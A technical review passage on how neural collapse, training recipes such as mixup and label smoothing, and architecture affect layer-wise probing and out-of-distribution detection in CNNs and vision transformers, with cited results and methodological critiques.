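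Part of the earlier layers' advantage depends on the data used to train the probe, rather than on information lost in the penultimate layer. On Waterbirds, a probe trained only on the original, unbalanced images had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4% on a ResNet-50's penultimate layer and 86.7% one layer earlier. With probes trained on group-balanced held-out images, the two layers scored 93.9% and 94.0%. The penultimate features still contained the information needed to classify the rare groups, but the probe trained on the original images did not use it.

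Uselis and Oh explain the results by sensitivity to shift. They score each group of images by dividing the average squared distance between training and test features by the average squared distance among training features, then measuring how far the ratio is from 1. In the penultimate layer, the minority groups' ratios were furthest from 1. But the score also rises when training features collapse and test features do not. If the average squared distance is 0.01 among the training images and 0.04 between them and the test images, the ratio is 4 even if both sets come from the same source. The score may therefore partly reflect the network's tight fit to a few minority images.

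For vision transformers, the clearest layer-by-layer results come from Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*. They probed a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, using 11 datasets that included flowers, sketches and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On flowers, a dataset close to the pre-training data, the last layers were among the best. On heavily corrupted images, accuracy peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. When they first fine-tuned the whole network on a dataset, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers.

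They ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, assuming that a larger shift lowers accuracy. In its version of the experiment, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that these accuracies range from 99.2% on flowers to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise. Noise also destroys information, so a noisy dataset may be harder to classify as well as further from the pre-training data.

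Odonnat and colleagues also probed the small network inside each transformer block, which expands the 768 features to 3,072, applies an activation function and reduces them to 768 again. On speckle noise, the best probe after the activation reached 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for the best probe on a block's output. On pets it did worse, at 83.5% compared with 89.2%. The activation gives the probe four times as many features, computed non-linearly, so some of the gain under noise may come from a more flexible probe. Odonnat and colleagues did not measure collapse in any layer, so the drop in the ViT's last layers could come from specialisation to the pre-training classes without the tight clusters of neural collapse.

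## Separating the effect of architecture from the effect of training

Networks with the same architecture can differ in OOD detection about as much as CNNs differ from vision transformers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, and the networks' average AUROCs ranged from 70.6 to 89.7. A gap between two published networks is therefore weak evidence about architecture or collapse unless the networks were trained in the same way.

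### Why published networks are hard to compare

Published CNNs and vision transformers usually differ in pre-training data, augmentation, loss function and image size, and some transformers are also trained by distillation. For example, the ViT that beat the DeiT by 17 points of AUROC with NECO was trained on a larger dataset and used larger images. A single comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed when several factors change at once.

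Separating the effect of architecture from the effect of training requires training both architectures with each recipe. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) did this for mixup, the part of the recipe that blends pairs of training images and their labels. With a mixing weight of 0.7, a cat image and a dog image become one image labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent.

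| Network | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| ViT-B | 60.0 | 69.8 |

The CNN leads by 20 points without mixup and by 12 points with it. Comparing a CNN trained without mixup to a ViT trained with it would give a lead of 10 points, and the opposite pairing would give 21. The effect of architecture also depends on whether mixup is used, because mixup helped the ViT by almost 10 points and the CNN by 1.4. The gains from mixup may be somewhat inflated, since Fisher and colleagues chose the best run with mixup and then repeated it without mixup.

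### 56 ResNet-50s

Krumpl and colleagues held architecture and pre-training data constant by comparing only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and they cropped all test images to the same size. The networks included 15 trained on adversarial examples, 22 with different augmentations, seven with contrastive or self-supervised methods, and ten with modern recipes that combine several techniques. The researchers ran 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, which ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images, and averaged the AUROC over all combinations.

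| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest attack on colour values | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| Modern recipe (timm A2) | 79.86 | 86.74 |
| Modern recipe (TorchVision 2) | 80.92 | 74.33 |

AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. The network trained by supervised contrastive learning is within 0.3 points of the AugMix network in accuracy, but its AUROC is more than ten points lower. Contrastive learning pulls the features of same-class images together, so we might expect its classes to be tightly clustered. Krumpl and colleagues did not measure NC1, so we cannot tell whether the contrastive network had collapsed more.

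Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Most of the networks in that range had been through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.19%, detection had a weak tendency to get worse with accuracy, with a correlation of −0.08.

The second figure understates the decline because it apparently counts each combination of network, detector and dataset as a separate point, so the large differences between detectors and datasets obscure the differences between networks. If we instead use the averages that Krumpl and colleagues list for the 26 networks above 76.19%, the correlation is about −0.5.

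The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the network for 10% and the detector for 7%. Another 21% came from the interaction between network and detector, so a detector that works well on one network may work badly on another. ReAct, which caps unusually large features, had an FPR95 of 16.8% on iNaturalist with the original recipe and 88.6% with TorchVision 2. The same change of recipe raised FPR95 from 30.6% to 77.5% when the largest logit was the score.

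From the original recipe to mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2, the features had smaller norms and varied less, and their participation ratio fell. The lower ratio means that the features used fewer directions, but it is not evidence of collapse. These networks were also worse at separating OOD images from in-distribution ones, at least with detectors that depend on logits or on large features. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, were more stable.

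Krumpl and colleagues repeated the comparison with four ViT-B/16 models, also trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting OOD images. The ViT that did so well with NECO had the same architecture but was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, so much of its lead probably comes from pre-training. But four models is a small sample, and the average over 21 detectors may be unfair to transformers because researchers developed many of these detectors on CNNs.

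### Label smoothing and mixup

Chou and colleagues took their older and newer ImageNet weights from torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models. The newer weights are more accurate but usually worse for OOD detection. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao traced most of the drop in detection performance to label smoothing and mixup, two parts of the newer training recipe. They saw the same drop in CNNs, Swin transformers and ViTs.

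To find the cause, they trained ResNet-18s on 200 ImageNet classes and added one part of the newer training recipe at a time. Longer training, a different weight decay, weight averaging and augmentations that don't change the labels made little difference. Mixup lowered the AUROC of the largest logit from 87.0 to 84.0, while accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.9%. Label smoothing also lowered the AUROC considerably, and the full recipe lowered it to 82.8.

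Label smoothing spreads a little of the right class's target probability equally over all classes. With C classes and strength δ, the right class gets a target of 1 − δ + δ/C and every other class gets δ/C. For ten classes and δ = 0.05, these are 0.955 and 0.005. With ordinary labels, the network can always lower its loss by raising the right class's logit. With these smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the right class's logit exceeds the others by log(0.955/0.005) ≈ 5.3, and it rises beyond that point. Mixup has a similar effect, because a target of 70% cat and 30% dog also penalises extreme logits.

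Shrinking the logits harms detection only if it changes the order of the scores, since AUROC depends only on that order. Suppose a familiar image has a largest logit of 10 and an unfamiliar one has 8. If both shrink by 30%, they become 7 and 5.6, which keeps the order the same. If the familiar image's logit shrinks by 40% and the other by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, so the unfamiliar image now has the higher score. Xiong and colleagues found this second pattern with both label smoothing and mixup.

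They then retrained only the last layer of the newer ResNet-50, without label smoothing or mixup. The table gives accuracy, and AUROC averaged over similar and dissimilar OOD data.

| | Older weights | Newer weights | Newer weights, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| ASH (prunes small features) | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| NNGuide (energy score and similarity to training images) | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |
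| ImageNet accuracy | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.3 |

Retraining restored the AUROC of the largest logit, so most of that loss came from the last layer rather than the features. FPR95 recovered only partly, to 63.1% compared with 53.0% for the older weights. NNGuide also stayed nine points behind, which suggests that the newer recipe somewhat damaged the features too.

### Does label smoothing increase collapse and harm detection?

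Label smoothing strengthens collapse. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and STL-10 for 800 epochs, with ordinary labels and with label smoothing (δ = 0.05). The smoothed networks had lower NC1 and NC2, and both measures fell sooner. They also had lower NC2 at the same NC1, and lower test error.

The smoothed loss explains both effects. It is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by the same finite amount for every image of a class, which gives those images a common target. At this minimum, the wrong classes also have equal logits, as they do in a simplex ETF. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target and constrains the wrong-class logits much less. NC1 and NC2 changed little for δ between 0.02 and 0.8, but were higher at very small δ and at very large δ, where smoothing weakens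 the training signal.

Together, the two papers suggest that more collapse can go with worse OOD detection, but Guo and colleagues did not test OOD detection, and Xiong and colleagues did not measure NC1. The networks also differed in dataset, training length and augmentation, so we cannot assume that Xiong and colleagues' smoothed networks had collapsed more. If they had, this would contradict the account in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, in which compact classes help detection because they overlap less with OOD features.

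NC1 would not explain most of the loss in detection performance. It depends only on the features, so retraining the last layer does not change it. Yet retraining that layer raised the AUROC of the largest logit by ten points. The detection performance of KNN, which uses only the features, hardly changed between the older and newer weights. Label smoothing is better evidence that detection can change without a change in NC1 than that collapse harms detection.

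Guo and colleagues found one way that collapse could do harm. During training on CIFAR-10, misclassified test images kept moving closer to the mean of the wrong class, and the network became more confident in its mistakes. After epoch 350, its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well, even though overall test loss was still falling. OOD images could also move onto the class means, as Haas and colleagues saw with images of house numbers.

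The effect of mixup is harder to describe as more or less collapse. In Fisher and colleagues' networks, the features of images blended from the same class gathered at the corners of a simplex ETF, while those of images blended from different classes formed channels along the decision boundaries. Unblended images can therefore cluster tightly by class while blended training images occupy the space between the clusters, which ordinary collapse would leave empty.

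This space matters for detection because blends resemble OOD images. Xiong and colleagues found that the closer a blend was to half and half, the harder it was to tell from an OOD image by its largest logit. They added a loss term that keeps the logits of ordinary images above those of blends, then retrained the last layer. The AUROC rose from 84.0 with plain mixup to 87.7, slightly above the 87.0 of the older recipe. Mixup is therefore compatible with good detection if the network is also trained to give blends lower logits than ordinary images.

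### Choosing a detector from collapse metrics

Collapse metrics might help to choose an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for a given network, since detectors suit some networks better than others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this with 20 detectors on VGG-13s and fine-tuned ViTs, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with merged classes, and TinyImageNet as training datasets. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

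Each network was described by eight collapse metrics measured on its training data. One is the original NC1, six measure how far the class means and the weight vectors are from having equal lengths and equal, maximal angles, and one measures NC3.

For every pair of networks, they then computed how much the eight metrics differed and how differently the networks ranked the detectors. In the May 2026 version of the paper, these two differences had a correlation of 0.64 for VGG-13s trained with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.68 and 0.31 for VGG-13s trained with two other losses, and 0.59 for the ViTs. Networks with similar geometry tended to rank the detectors similarly. The best single predictor in three of the four groups was how close the angles between weight vectors were to those of a simplex ETF, rather than NC1.

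Part of this correlation may come from the training datasets. The four datasets have different numbers of classes, which affects both the geometry and the difficulty of detection. Two networks trained on the same dataset may therefore resemble each other in both respects.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then built a selector that predicts which detectors will be competitive on a new network. For each combination of training settings and OOD group, they found the set of detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. They then fitted a logistic regression for each detector to estimate its probability of belonging to that set from the collapse metrics. The selector recommends every detector with a probability of at least 0.5. They fitted it on VGG-13s and applied it unchanged to ResNet-18s.

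The recommendations were scored by *regret*, which is how much worse the best recommended detector is than the best one available. Regret is measured in AUGRC, the average share of images that a system wrongly accepts as it accepts more and more of them, so lower is better. Suppose three detectors have AUGRCs of 10, 12 and 15. If the selector recommends the second and third, its regret is 12 − 10 = 2. Always using the third gives a regret of 15 − 10 = 5, so the selector cuts regret by 60%.

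The table compares the selector with the strongest fixed choice, a detector called CTM, which uses the cosine similarity between features.

| OOD data | Regret, always CTM | Regret, selector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.07 | 1.02 | 51% |
| Mid | 3.52 | 1.18 | 67% |
| Far | 2.40 | 0.39 | 84% |

The selector also received the identity of the training dataset. Without it, regret rose to 1.45, 1.44 and 0.40, so the reduction on near OOD data was only about 30%. Another version of the paper, whose selector uses only the eight metrics, reports reductions of 55% to 80%. That version standardises the metrics separately for each architecture, which requires a collection of trained networks and so can't be done with a single new network.

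The comparison favours the selector, because its regret is calculated from only the best detector on its list. The lists contained 4.2 to 6.5 detectors on average, whereas the fixed choice was a single detector. A list of five drawn at random from 20 would include the best one a quarter of the time. A user would still have to pick one detector from the list without knowing which was best, so the practical gain is probably smaller. A fixed list of the same length would be a fairer baseline.

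Even on this measure, the selector did worse than the best fixed choice on far OOD data when it could choose only among detectors that use logits or class probabilities. Its regret was 4.99, compared with 3.77 for the fixed choice.

Predicting which detector suits a network is also different from predicting how well the network will detect OOD images. Suppose three detectors have AUROCs of 95, 93 and 90 on one network and 75, 73 and 70 on another. The detectors rank in the same order on both networks, so a selector that picks the first has no regret on either, although detection is 20 points worse on the second. Neither the correlations nor the reductions in regret show that more collapsed networks detect OOD images better.

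Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the transfer only from one CNN to another, with one ResNet-18 run per setting and no training set larger than TinyImageNet. It is unknown whether a selector fitted on CNNs would work on vision transformers, and their results give reason for doubt. On the VGG-13s, the best detectors for near OOD data used logits, while the best for mid and far OOD data mostly used feature geometry. On the ViTs, the best detectors for mid and far OOD data mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions typical of familiar images.

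Keeping only the leading principal components of the features, computed over all classes, improved many detectors on the CNNs. On the ViTs, the largest gains came from computing the components separately for the predicted class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the CNNs are closer to collapse, while the ViTs retain variation from pre-training. If so, pre-training explains at least part of the difference, and their experiments cannot separate its effect from that of architecture.
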